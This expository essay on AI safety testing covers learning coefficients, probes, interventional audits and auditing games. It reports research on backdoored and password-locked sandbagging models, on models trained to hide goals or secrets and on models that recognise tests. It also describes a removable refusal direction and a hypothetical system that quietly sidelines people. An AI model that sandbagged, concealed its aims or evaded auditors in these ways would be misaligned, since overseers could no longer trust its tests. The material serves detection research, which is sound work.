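The exact LLC is the same for both networks, though this is inferred from its definition and is not an experimental result. A matrix change turns one network into the other, and any smooth, invertible change that preserves the loss also preserves the LLC. Here the change multiplies the volume of any region of weights by 51. Because this factor is the same at every tolerance, the volume shrinks at the same rate around both networks as the tolerance shrinks.

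We can also calculate the coefficient directly. Each network has six weights, but its outputs depend on only two numbers, the overall multipliers of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The loss near each solution is therefore a sum of two squares in suitable coordinates, so the coefficient is exactly 1 for both networks.

An estimate can still differ between the two networks, because the pull acts on the weights themselves and isn't preserved by the matrix change. For a loss shaped like a bowl, a direction with curvature $\mu$ contributes

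$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\mu}{\mu + \gamma/(n\beta)}$$

to the estimate, a formula that Ji and colleagues give in a slightly different form. A very steep direction contributes almost 1/2, as it should, but a shallow one contributes less. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated with variance 1, the plain network has two directions with a curvature of 3. The rigged network has one with a curvature of about 5,103 and one of about 2.5. The table shows what a perfect sampler would then report.

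| | Plain network | Rigged network |
|---|---|---|
| Exact LLC | 1 | 1 |
| Estimate with a weak pull ($n\beta$ = 1,086, $\gamma$ = 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Estimate with the settings of the Pythia study ($n\beta$ = 30, $\gamma$ = 300) | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Output at (1, 1) after one training step | 2.31 | −2.69 |

So the estimate distinguishes the networks only when it is far from the quantity it is meant to measure. The difference comes from the rigged network's steep curvature, which anyone with access to the weights could measure more simply. Steep curvature isn't a reliable warning either, because changing a ReLU neuron's weights from 2 and 3 to 20 and 0.3 also increases curvature without adding hidden contributions that a training step could expose.

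Lau and colleagues treat this sensitivity to scale as a problem to correct. They rescaled two neighbouring layers of a ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, which would normally force the sampler to take impractically small steps. When they adjusted the step size separately for each group of weights, the estimates stayed the same despite the rescaling. Correcting the estimator in this way could therefore make it worse at detecting this kind of hidden difference.

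Two equivalent networks can have equal coefficients even when no smooth change of weights connects them. For example, the two tanh networks with an idle second neuron both have a coefficient of 3/2, although training could bring that neuron into use in only one of them. They differ only in multiplicity, which is 1 for that network and 2 for the other, and the usual estimator doesn't estimate multiplicity.

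### Could it detect a backdoor?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a password. Suppose a ReLU neuron detects the password and stays switched off on all other inputs. If the researcher's data never contain the password, small changes to the neuron's weights don't affect the loss, so the neuron contributes nothing to the exact LLC. A neuron that never switches on also contributes nothing, so the exact LLC is the same in both cases.

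This is also an inference from the definition, and a real backdoor might involve weights that also process ordinary text. The LLC estimate might then change, particularly if the samples move far enough to switch the hidden neuron on, but researchers would still need to work out why. A single estimate for the whole model can stay the same if one mechanism becomes simpler while another becomes more complex. Estimating the LLC separately for each component, as Ji and colleagues did, makes this less likely but doesn't identify the computation.

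The direction of a change in the LLC also does not show whether the change is dangerous. In the example from Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, the misaligned shortcut was simpler than the intended solution, so learning it would give a lower LLC. The transformers that lost their general method for fitting linear rules moved towards a more complex solution, with a higher LLC. A developer who saw the LLC rise or fall would have to find out what the model had learned to judge whether the change was dangerous.

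Published tests of the LLC on a backdoor or a jailbreak are hard to find. Estan Ruiz's project plan, *Singular learning theory for LLM interpretability and alignment*, proposes giving language models different kinds of safety training, tracking the LLC during training and checking whether it is related to how easily the models can be jailbroken. The project has no results yet. Since any fine-tuning might change the LLC, the experiment would also need models fine-tuned on ordinary data for comparison. To show that the LLC adds something to behavioural testing, researchers would have to use it to predict which of several models with the same jailbreak scores will fail on new attacks or after further training.

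## What do safety testers gain by looking inside a model?

The local learning coefficient summarises how the loss responds to changes in the weights. A tester with white-box access can also examine a model's parts directly, by recording activations, or by changing an activation or a weight and checking the effect on the output. He et al., who built the pair of noisy networks with matching outputs, worked out when such an experiment can settle a claim about how a network computes, and how many trials it needs.

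### What an experiment can certify

An experiment can establish a claim about a mechanism only if the real mechanism gives different results from every mechanism that would make the claim false. He and colleagues measure this difference with the information distance,

$$D^* = \max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta'}\ \sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_{\theta}\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the real mechanism and $\theta'$ is any mechanism that would make the claim false. Each $a$ is something the experimenter can do, such as setting the input and recording one neuron. The share of trials spent on $a$ is $w_a$, and $P^a$ gives the probabilities of its possible results. KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average evidence that one trial provides against $\theta'$. The formula uses the $\theta'$ that is hardest to rule out when the experimenter divides the trials in the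 best possible way.

If the experimenter accepts a probability $\alpha$ of certifying a false claim, the average number of trials must be at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}.$$

For example, suppose the claim is that copying the outputs of two particular attention heads changes a model's answer more than 90% of the time, and the true rate is 95%. The hardest alternative to rule out is a rate of exactly 90%, and each trial provides 0.0167 units of evidence against it. With $\alpha$ at 5%, $\log(1/\alpha)$ is 3.0, so the experimenter needs at least 179 trials on average. If the true rate is 91%, the claim is still true, but the minimum rises to about 5,200 trials.

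If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials is enough. $D^*$ is zero for the two noisy networks when the experimenter can only read their outputs at the matching delay. Recording one interior unit provides about 0.18 units of evidence per trial, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 17 trials. Recording all four interior units reduces that to about four trials. Both figures allow for a sensor that gives a wrong reading in one trial out of ten. He and colleagues also prove that every recurrent network has a twin without feedback loops that matches its outputs at any one chosen delay, so this pair isn't a special case.

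### Auditing seven language models

He and colleagues then applied the theory to seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights. All 223 claims in their main audit had the form "at most $k$ attention heads suffice" for a task. The tasks were completing sentences with the right name, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. As in the GPT-2 experiments, a set of heads suffices if copying its outputs from a second prompt switches the answer more often than a chosen threshold, which ranged from 50% to 98% here.

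For each claim, the researchers searched for promising sets of heads and ran a pilot. They then recorded the claim, with a predicted range for the number of interventions needed, before starting the real audit on newly drawn prompts. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range 89% of the time.

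Certifying that no smaller set would do takes much more work, because the experimenter has to rule out every smaller set. Testing each head in a model individually took about 1,000 interventions, and testing every pair took 100,000 to 300,000.

The care is worthwhile because the usual shortcut, trying many sets of heads on one batch of prompts and reporting the best, favours sets that score well by chance. When the best set actually missed the threshold by half a percentage point, the shortcut still gave a false pass 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

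A separate audit is closer to safety testing. In each of the five models that refused most harmful requests, the researchers looked for a single direction in the activations that refusal depends on. Certifying a direction took at most 200 interventions. The models refused 65% to 91% of harmful requests before the researchers removed that direction, and at most 1.4% afterwards. Counting refusals could not have shown that they depended on a single, easily removed direction.

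These certificates don't show that a model is safe. They also hold only for prompts drawn in the same way as those in the audit, a weakness they share with the 3/n rule for behavioural tests. Even if two heads carry the answer in every sentence about Mary and John, the model might use a different mechanism for a sentence in Welsh.

### What can stay hidden from someone who looks inside

Seeing only part of a network can leave a question about it unanswered. In one experiment, He and colleagues recorded three units of a four-unit network and tried to infer its integrated information, a measure of how much the network's parts act on each other as a whole. Networks with values anywhere from 0 to 1.13 bits gave identical recordings, and the highest possible value for a network of that size is 1.21 bits. Running more trials didn't narrow the range.

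With two unrecorded units, the recordings depended only on the product of the units' reliabilities (0 for guessing, 1 for never making a mistake). Reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 gave the same recordings as 0.64 and 0.5, since both products are 0.32. An experimenter who could set one of the unrecorded units, even once, could tell these cases apart, so being allowed to intervene can help more than recording for longer.

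Someone with a model's full weights can record every activation, but activations depend on the input. In the scoring program from earlier, the weight for Welsh, $w_2$, has no effect during English tests, so recording every activation in those tests can't distinguish the safe version from the one that helps with harmful requests in Welsh. Reading $w_2$ is enough to tell them apart, because it is −5 in the bad version. But that program has only two weights, both labelled. In a language model, nobody knows which of the billions of weights to read, or what a suspicious value would look like.

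Even a complete record of a tiny network can support several explanations of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One method is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then output 1 if the first condition holds but the second doesn't. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either condition holds. These methods have different intermediate values, but the neurons may not show which one the network uses.

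Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms for how a network computes XOR, and both matched the network perfectly. For each algorithm, they altered the activations that supposedly stored an intermediate value, and the output changed exactly as it would if the network were running that algorithm. Several different parts of the network could also compute XOR by themselves, and each part had several valid interpretations.

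Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that several explanations can fit the same network, since it could be enough for an explanation to predict what the network does or help people control it. That seems good enough for XOR, because there are only four possible inputs and every explanation gives the right answer for all four. But a safety tester wants an explanation in order to predict what a model will do on untested inputs, where two explanations that fit the tested prompts equally well may lead to different predictions.

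Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid the problem by asking whether two models work in the same way, without describing how either one works. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task. Then they check whether a variant's activations resemble those of its parent more than those of the other model. The two models score 1 if the parent is closer only half the time, and 0 if it is always closer.

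One test of the method used six handwritten algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks for each algorithm. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs that used different sorting methods averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one network sorted and the other counted averaged 0.01. On the Mary-and-John task, models from the GPT-2 family averaged 0.13 with models from the Pythia family, while the averages within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92. Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families, so the score agrees with independent evidence. The comparison covers one task at a time, and making the variants requires knowing which parts of the model don't matter for that task.

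### Probes at the last layer

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, for example to detect whether the model is lying. A probe made for one model may not work on another, even one with the same outputs. Lee and Kondor's theorem shows how to convert a probe at the last hidden layer so that it works on the other model.

Under the theorem's conditions, exactly one invertible matrix turns the first model's final hidden states into the second's. If the last layer also adds a constant to each score, the map can include a fixed shift, making it affine.

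For example, suppose the first model's states are $(h_1, h_2)$ and a probe raises an alarm when $h_1 - h_2$ is above 2.5. The second model stores $(h_1 + h_2,\ h_2)$ instead. On an input where the first model's state is (3, 1), the probe gives 3 − 1 = 2, so there is no alarm. The second model's state is (4, 1), so the same probe gives 4 − 1 = 3 and raises a false alarm. The converted probe subtracts twice the second number from the first, which gives 4 − 2 = 2, the same value as in the first model.

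Testers should therefore refit or convert their probes after any update, even one that seems to have changed nothing. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version of the theorem for models whose outputs nearly agree. They moved safety probes from one 7-billion-weight model to another from a different company without using any labelled examples from the second.

Under the same conditions, the last layer loses no information when it turns the hidden state into scores, so one can calculate the hidden state from the scores. A tester who sees the full list of output scores can therefore find anything a linear probe finds at the last layer, without looking inside the model. If the scores for three tokens are $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_1 + h_2$, the alarm in the example is the first score minus the second. Most testers only see text, so such a probe can still help them. But if two models have exactly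 the same output scores, any difference a probe could detect between them must be in an earlier layer.

### Are probes better than reading the output?

Most lie-detecting probes read earlier layers. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that simple probes separated deceptive from honest answers by Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. Their scores were between 0.96 and 0.999, where 0.5 is chance. But the deception in those datasets was also visible in the text, and the probes sometimes flagged conversations just for being about deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that probes of this kind did poorly on a more varied collection of deceptive answers.

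A probe is better compared with a careful reader of the model's text. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) made this comparison on mathematics problems where the researchers could verify the deception. The probes did about as well as GPT-5 reading the model's reasoning and answer, and better than the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano. A probe takes almost no compute to run, so it is useful even if it is only as accurate as a reader. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reviews other comparisons, some of which favoured probes and some of which favoured text readers.

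A tester who already reads a model's text needs to know how much a probe adds. The tester can give the same monitor the text alone, then the text with the probe's scores, and count how many more lies it catches with the scores.

### Auditing games

An auditing game is a more realistic test. One team builds a model with a hidden flaw, and another team has to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its answers were scored, and to conceal that aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the aim.

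Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an AI agent that played the same game. The agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many runs raised this to 42%. Interpretability and a search through the model's training data were key to winning, but even someone with the full weights may not have that data.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute in which the auditors did badly. A team of three or four people was given five models, two of which had learned to sandbag, meaning to do worse on tests than they could. One, Cedar, was a 70-billion-weight model that imitated the answers of an 8-billion-weight model unless the prompt contained a password. The other, Oak, did badly only on hacking exercises. Two of the three honest models had distracting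 habits, such as overusing double negatives.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try any prompt and use probes for deception, but not train the models. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The probes had detected Cedar's deception on many tasks, but they had also raised false alarms over the double negatives, so the auditors didn't rely on them.

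In the second phase, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores sharply, and the auditors increased their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They also stopped suspecting one of the honest models, but they ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises and wrongly became less suspicious of it. They finished with two correct judgements out of five.

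Cedar nearly matches another model on the tests but has very different abilities. The difference appeared when the auditors changed the weights, as it did in the relearning experiments on models that had learned to withhold facts. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that one correct example was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. Some honest models improved too, so an improvement doesn't prove sandbagging. The researchers also warn that models with passwords may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own. The game had only one team of auditors, so it can't show how often such methods would succeed.

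### When questions work better than internals

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the behaviour and won if any was right.

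Three of the tools got text from a model in unusual ways. With prefilling, the agent writes the beginning of the model's reply and the model continues it. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. With text completion, the model continues plain text outside any conversation. The agent did no better with these tools when it had to write its own inputs, but it did much better when a second AI model supplied a wide variety of inputs.

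| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, with the agent's own inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with inputs from a second model | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with inputs from a second model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with inputs from a second model | 58.0% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The last row shows the worst of the white-box tools, which pushed the activations towards honesty. It made models confess to faults they didn't have, so the agent wasted time on false leads. Other tools listed the concepts active inside the model or described its activations in words. On the easiest group of models, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

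Looking at internals did help in some cases. By chatting with one of the models, the agent found its bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts. It found the bias in 8 attempts with a list of active concepts and in 14 with descriptions of the activations. But it found the bias in 15 attempts with prefilling and in 15 with text completion.

In another model, which cheated on programming tests, the list of concepts pointed to competitive programming. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, asked some general coding questions and missed the cheating. So part of the problem is that the agent didn't always use the evidence well. A better investigator might gain more from the same tools.

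*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with models that kept a secret, such as the user's gender. When the tester started the model's reply with words like "My secret is:", a small AI auditor discovered the secret more than 90% of the time in two of three settings. Reading the activations also helped, but less, partly because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, which leaves no trace of it in the activations.

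To check the white-box gains, Cywiński and colleagues also gave the auditor the same kind of information from a copy of the model that had never learned the secret. This didn't help in two of the three settings, so the gains there had come from the secret-keeping model's activations.

These studies don't show that black-box testing is enough. Text completion did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, perhaps because such models can write similar documents when prompted. The hardest models in *AuditBench* had learned from example conversations and had been trained hardest not to confess. No tool, black-box or internal, raised the success rate on those models by more than 2.1 percentage points. All the hidden behaviours also came from deliberate, narrow fine-tuning. A flaw that developed gradually in ordinary training might be easier or harder to find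 with either kind of tool.

### Who gets to look inside

Developers already use internal measurements in their own safety work. Anthropic has used its investigating agent, which has interpretability tools, on real models as well as in games. By 2026, its system cards, such as the one for Claude Mythos 5.2, also reported internal signs that a model recognised a test. Only people with access to the model's activations can check these measurements.

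Cywiński and colleagues wrote in 2025 that outside auditors generally had only black-box access to models before release, despite calls for more. Black-box access also varies. Prefilling and text completion need no access to weights or activations, but an ordinary chat window doesn't offer them, so a tester limited to a chat window can't use the methods that did best in *AuditBench*.

A developer could provide much of what worked in these games without sharing the weights. It could let auditors write the start of a reply, see the full output probabilities or get scores from a probe they designed. It could also fine-tune the model for them. The training that exposed Cedar used one correct answer to a test question, and an auditor could send that answer to the developer and get back only the new test scores.

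## How much should internal change count when a model is judged safe?

Testers need access to a model's internals only if what they find there should affect whether they call the model safe. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that it should. Their position paper makes roughly this argument:

1. Two networks can perform equally well on the training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways.
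2. These internal differences make the networks generalise differently, which means that they behave differently on inputs unlike the training data.
3. People use widely deployed models in situations that neither training nor testing covered.
4. So standard testing can't give assurance that such a model is safe.

The experiments on networks with equal accuracy support the first premise, and the limits of test sampling support the third.

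The paper also draws the stronger conclusion that aligning AI through its training data requires a deep understanding of how the data shape a model's internal structure and how that structure determines generalisation. It compares AI development to the chemical industry. Engineers choose the ingredients and can predict the final loss, but unlike chemists, they don't know in advance what properties the product will have.

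The four steps don't fully support this second conclusion. Even if tests can't show that a model is safe, other precautions might limit the harm it can do, just as a bank can require a second signature on large payments without understanding how the cashier thinks.

### Which internal differences matter?

The second premise is the weakest because it is ambiguous. It could mean that networks of the same design must differ internally if they behave differently, which is true. It could also mean that any internal difference changes behaviour, which is false, since swapping two neurons in a layer along with their connections leaves the outputs unchanged. The argument needs a claim between these two, that internal differences among models that pass the same tests often lead to different behaviour on untested inputs.

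The two programs that add up the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ show how this can happen. Suppose they run on a simple machine that stores numbers up to 255 and starts again from zero at 256. The first program keeps a running total, and the second multiplies $n$ by $n+1$ and then halves the result. They agree for every $n$ up to 15. For $n = 16$, the first correctly gives 136, but the second gives 8, because the machine stores 16 × 17 = 272 as 16 before halving it. A tester who only tried numbers up to 15 would pass both programs, while someone who knew how the second one worked could predict the failure without running it.

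The difference in method matters here because the programs store numbers of different sizes, which would affect the answer only for inputs larger than any tested. Similarly, the copies of BERT that relied on shared words did as well as the others except on inputs where those words were misleading. Other internal differences may never matter. For example, there is no evidence that the number of neurons carrying the answer affected how the odd-and-even networks generalised.

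A changed weight is therefore a good reason to repeat the tests but weak evidence of danger by itself. The change matters more if it affects parts of the model that the tests don't exercise, or if someone will train the model further, since models with identical outputs can respond differently to the next update.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about patterns that models may pick up from real data. In one of their examples, a highly capable system learns that human decisions are comparatively poor and sidelines people without ever openly contradicting them. In a short test, it might ask for approval just as often as a system that takes human decisions seriously. The example is hypothetical, but it shows the kind of difference the second premise depends on.

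### Is trial and error enough?

One opposing view is that empirical methods will be enough. Developers built today's models with essentially no theory of how internal structure affects generalisation. Training on human feedback has been surprisingly effective at turning systems that predict the next word into useful assistants. Perhaps developers can keep finding problems and fixing them. Doctors also prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. (A drug can't recognise that it is in a trial, however, and some language models can recognise tests.)

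Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply with the history of steam engines. The Industrial Revolution began with practical tinkering. As engineers pushed engines to higher pressures and temperatures, accidents killed people, and the British and French governments investigated. Making engines safe then came to require a deeper understanding of thermodynamics, the science of heat and energy. The researchers see the same pattern in later technologies such as nuclear reactors.

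The comparison does show that a good record under ordinary conditions is weak evidence about extreme ones, and that theory can help with the extremes. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is roughly

$$\frac{\text{pressure} \times \text{radius}}{\text{wall thickness}},$$

so an engineer knows that four times the pressure means four times the stress, and can reject a boiler without bursting it. Thermodynamics is also encouraging in another way. It describes steam with a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, and doesn't track every molecule. A theory of neural networks might similarly not need to explain every weight.

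But while a steam engineer knows to watch the pressure, nobody has a short list of the quantities that become extreme when a language model enters an unfamiliar situation. The history also partly supports the empiricists, because engines ran for decades before the theory existed and accidents helped prompt it. Learning from accidents is acceptable if the early ones are small enough to survive, so the comparison is most persuasive to people who already think the first serious AI accident could be very large. It also gives no reason to prefer singular learning theory to other theories.

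### What if understanding is out of reach?

Others agree that deep understanding would help but doubt that anyone can achieve it. A large model has billions of weights, and even a network that computes XOR with six hidden neurons had several perfect explanations. They think researchers should focus on policy and on safeguards around the model.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. These tools have revealed interpretable structure in large language models, such as features for individual people and emotions. The same researchers also suggest that larger models might be easier to understand, because extra capacity could let them settle on simpler structures that many models share. They quote the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who wrote in 1926 that the inside of a star seemed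 less accessible than anything else in the universe, although physicists were learning about it.

These replies are evidence against the claim that models are completely impenetrable. They don't show that researchers will understand enough to rule out dangerous behaviour, which is much harder than finding some features that make sense. The paper concedes that this much understanding may well be out of reach. The story about stars is also subject to selection bias, since people are less likely to retell cases where a hard problem was never solved.

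If we can't be assured that a model is safe without understanding its internals, and that understanding is impossible, behavioural tests are still not sufficient. Developers would have to rely on limiting what models can do, accept more risk or not deploy some models at all.

### Why most useful tests are still behavioural

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that practically all useful safety assessments are currently behavioural, because the science of model internals is too immature to support rigorous assessments. They distinguish a model's capabilities from its propensities. A model may be capable of helping someone make a bioweapon but have no propensity to do so. Researchers could in principle assess either by studying the model's behaviour or its internals, which gives four kinds of assessment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on behavioural tests of propensities.

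The auditing experiments mostly support them, since chatting with a model in unusual ways often revealed as much as looking inside it. The finding that refusals depended on a single direction in the activations is an exception, though it doesn't establish how a model will behave in general. So the claim is about right for deciding whether to release a model, but too strong if "useful" includes giving testers extra evidence.

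This view is compatible with the position paper because Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe what testers can do now, while Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe what they think testers will need.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young object that questionnaires for models lack construct validity, meaning they don't measure what they are supposed to measure. People who score high on an extraversion questionnaire should behave in an extraverted way. An internal measure should meet the same standard. If a developer claims that a certain pattern of activations indicates honesty, somebody has to check that models with this pattern lie less often in new situations. Internal tests can therefore supplement behavioural evidence, but researchers still need behavioural evidence to validate them.

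### Is singular learning theory the right theory?

Even if safety does require theory, it may not be this one. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that it doesn't explain why neural networks generalise well. Supporters of the theory often describe a Bayesian learner's preference for low learning coefficients as a preference for simple solutions, which tend to generalise. Skalse objects that a low coefficient need not mean a simple function. His example is a learner with 15 weights that fits polynomials:

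$$f(x) = \theta_1x^4 + \theta_2\theta_3x^3 + \theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2 + \theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x + \theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}.$$

Suppose the only data point is $f(1) = 1$. This learner will tend to choose $f(x) = x^4$ over the simpler constant function $f(x) = 1$, which most people would guess. It has more freedom around $x^4$ because there are many ways to make the long products zero.

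Skalse says that $x^4$ has the lowest learning coefficient. When each function in turn is the target, the volume formula gives a coefficient of 5/2 for both, and $x^4$ has the advantage only in multiplicity, by 11 to 7. A smaller learner, $f(x) = ax^4 + b^3$, illustrates his point without this complication. Near the solution $x^4$, where $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the loss rises as the square of the change in $a$ and the sixth power of the change in $b$, so the coefficient is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. Near the constant solution, where $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the loss rises as the square of each change, so the coefficient is 1. The learner is biased towards $x^4$ only because its weights encode the constant as a cube.

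Murfet replied that the coefficient measures how easily a particular learner can refine weights that are almost right, and wasn't meant to show how simple a function is in itself. He agreed that the theory helps to explain how a model with more weights than it needs can generalise well, but not yet why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. He also agreed that some writing about the theory had suggested that it explains more than this. Skalse accepted that his example is artificial, and he expects low coefficients to go with simple functions in real networks. His complaint is that this is an assumption the theory doesn't prove.

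Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that the theory does make a definite prediction about generalisation. With $n$ examples and a learning coefficient of $\lambda$, a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data is about $\lambda/n$. For example, a coefficient of 5 and 1,000 examples give an expected error of about 0.005. He acknowledged that most people don't train networks in a Bayesian way and often want to know things other than this error.

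Skalse also doubts that researchers could learn what a network might do by studying a few highly singular points. The crossing loss from earlier, $x^2y^2$, is zero on the same two lines as $\min(|x|, |y|)$, but the second loss has sharp edges. The part of the lines where both coordinates are within 0.1 of the crossing makes up 10% of their length. With the smooth loss and a tolerance of 0.000001, this central area contains 42% of the low-loss region, and its share grows as the tolerance shrinks. With the sharp-edged loss, its share stays at about 10%, so the low-loss region isn't concentrated around the crossing. The theorems require a smooth loss (strictly, an analytic one), and ReLU networks don't have one, although smooth functions can approximate them.

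A later post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, raises the related problem that real losses may almost never contain an exact singularity. Add a very shallow bowl to the crossing:

$$x^2y^2 + 0.000001\,(x^2 + y^2).$$

At a tolerance of 0.0001, the low-loss region still looks like a cross. It looks like an ordinary bowl only at tolerances below about a trillionth, yet that is enough to change the exact coefficient from 1/2 to 1. A learner would need roughly a trillion examples to detect the difference. The post argues that models with very many weights may never have enough data for the theory's limit to describe them. It says Timaeus's measurements of how the loss responds to changes in the weights are still valuable, because they are informative whether or not there is an exact singularity nearby.

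The theory may not give safety testers anything they can use, since ordinary tests could have found the same abilities in the small models. That is a reason not to let the learning coefficient decide whether a model is safe to release. The research needn't be abandoned, though, because it makes sense to try a new method on things that can be checked in other ways.

### Do capable models end up alike?

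Mathematically, networks with the same outputs can be very different inside, but training may rarely produce such networks. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that models' internal representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even if one learned from images and another from text. If this Platonic Representation Hypothesis is right, the same behaviour is better evidence of the same mechanisms than the mathematics suggests. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", although it finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

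The position paper's appeal to shared structure creates some tension in its argument. If large models become more alike, they may be easier to understand, but there is also less reason to expect important differences between models with equal test results.

Some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can get higher similarity scores even if they have nothing in common. For random activations with $d$ dimensions, compared on $n$ inputs, the popular measure CKA gives a score of about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.5 for 1,000 dimensions and 0.8 for 4,000. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. This means 144 comparisons for two 12-layer models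 and 2,304 for two 48-layer models.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs, so that one model's activations for a picture of a cat might be paired with the other's for a description of a bus. They repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, on many shuffled versions and counted only similarity above what shuffling usually produced. Overall similarity then largely stopped increasing with model size. The models still tended to agree on which inputs were each other's nearest neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

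Researchers still disagree about how to interpret this. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes it as a warning that some of the reported alignment may be spurious. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the measures differ in scale and in what they compare, so the contrast between local and global similarity is hard to interpret. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting for the search over layers can itself remove a trend in overall similarity, and conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

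For safety, it matters more whether models with similar representations also use them similarly. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They split each model's layers at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly.

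| What they compared | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Layers before the split | 0.875 |
| Layers after the split | 0.274 |
| Problems that most models failed | 0.897 |
| Problems that most models solved | 0.830 |
| Two models giving different answers | 0.951 |
| Two models giving the same answer | 0.906 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |

The models represented the problems similarly and then diverged as they prepared an answer. Similarity was higher when two models gave different answers, so it did not reliably indicate agreement. Untrained models also had a high similarity score, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from the models' design rather than what they learned.

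These figures need caution. Usama and Chang used ordinary CKA scores with only about 200 problems in some groups, so the width effect probably inflated them. The models also have different vocabularies, so their later layers may prepare the same answer in different forms. Their accuracies ranged from 24.5% to 80.1%, so the study doesn't show how similar two models are internally when they are equally accurate.

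Mathematics was an exception, because the models were more alike on the problems they solved (0.89) than on those they failed (0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. They say this explanation still needs independent testing. If it is right, the same behaviour is good evidence of the same mechanism only for tasks with few methods that work. Refusing harmful requests doesn't look like such a task, because a model could pass many of the same tests by responding to certain words, the topic or the person's apparent purpose.

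Models that converge in the way that survived the corrections could still differ dangerously. Two models might both place a question about picking locks next to one about breaking into cars, yet one might answer and the other refuse. Even if all models converged on the same mechanisms, they might share the same flaw, and comparing them with each other would not reveal it.

### Why reading the weights can mislead

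Looking inside a model also seems less promising for singular models. Watanabe, quoted by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, writes that in these models "the role of the parameter is not uniquely determined", so checking the parameters can't establish whether learning followed the designer's intention.

In a straight line, $y = ax + b$, each parameter has a fixed role, so a designer who wants a slope of 2 can check whether $a$ is 2. In the two-neuron tanh network, the weights (−4, 1, 5, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 7) both compute tanh(x). An inspector might think that the outgoing weight of −4 makes the output fall as the input rises, although the other neuron more than cancels this effect, or that the 7 matters, although that neuron contributes nothing. Comparing a network's weights with a list of expected values could therefore fail a good network or, if the inspector looked at only some of the weights,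 pass a bad one.

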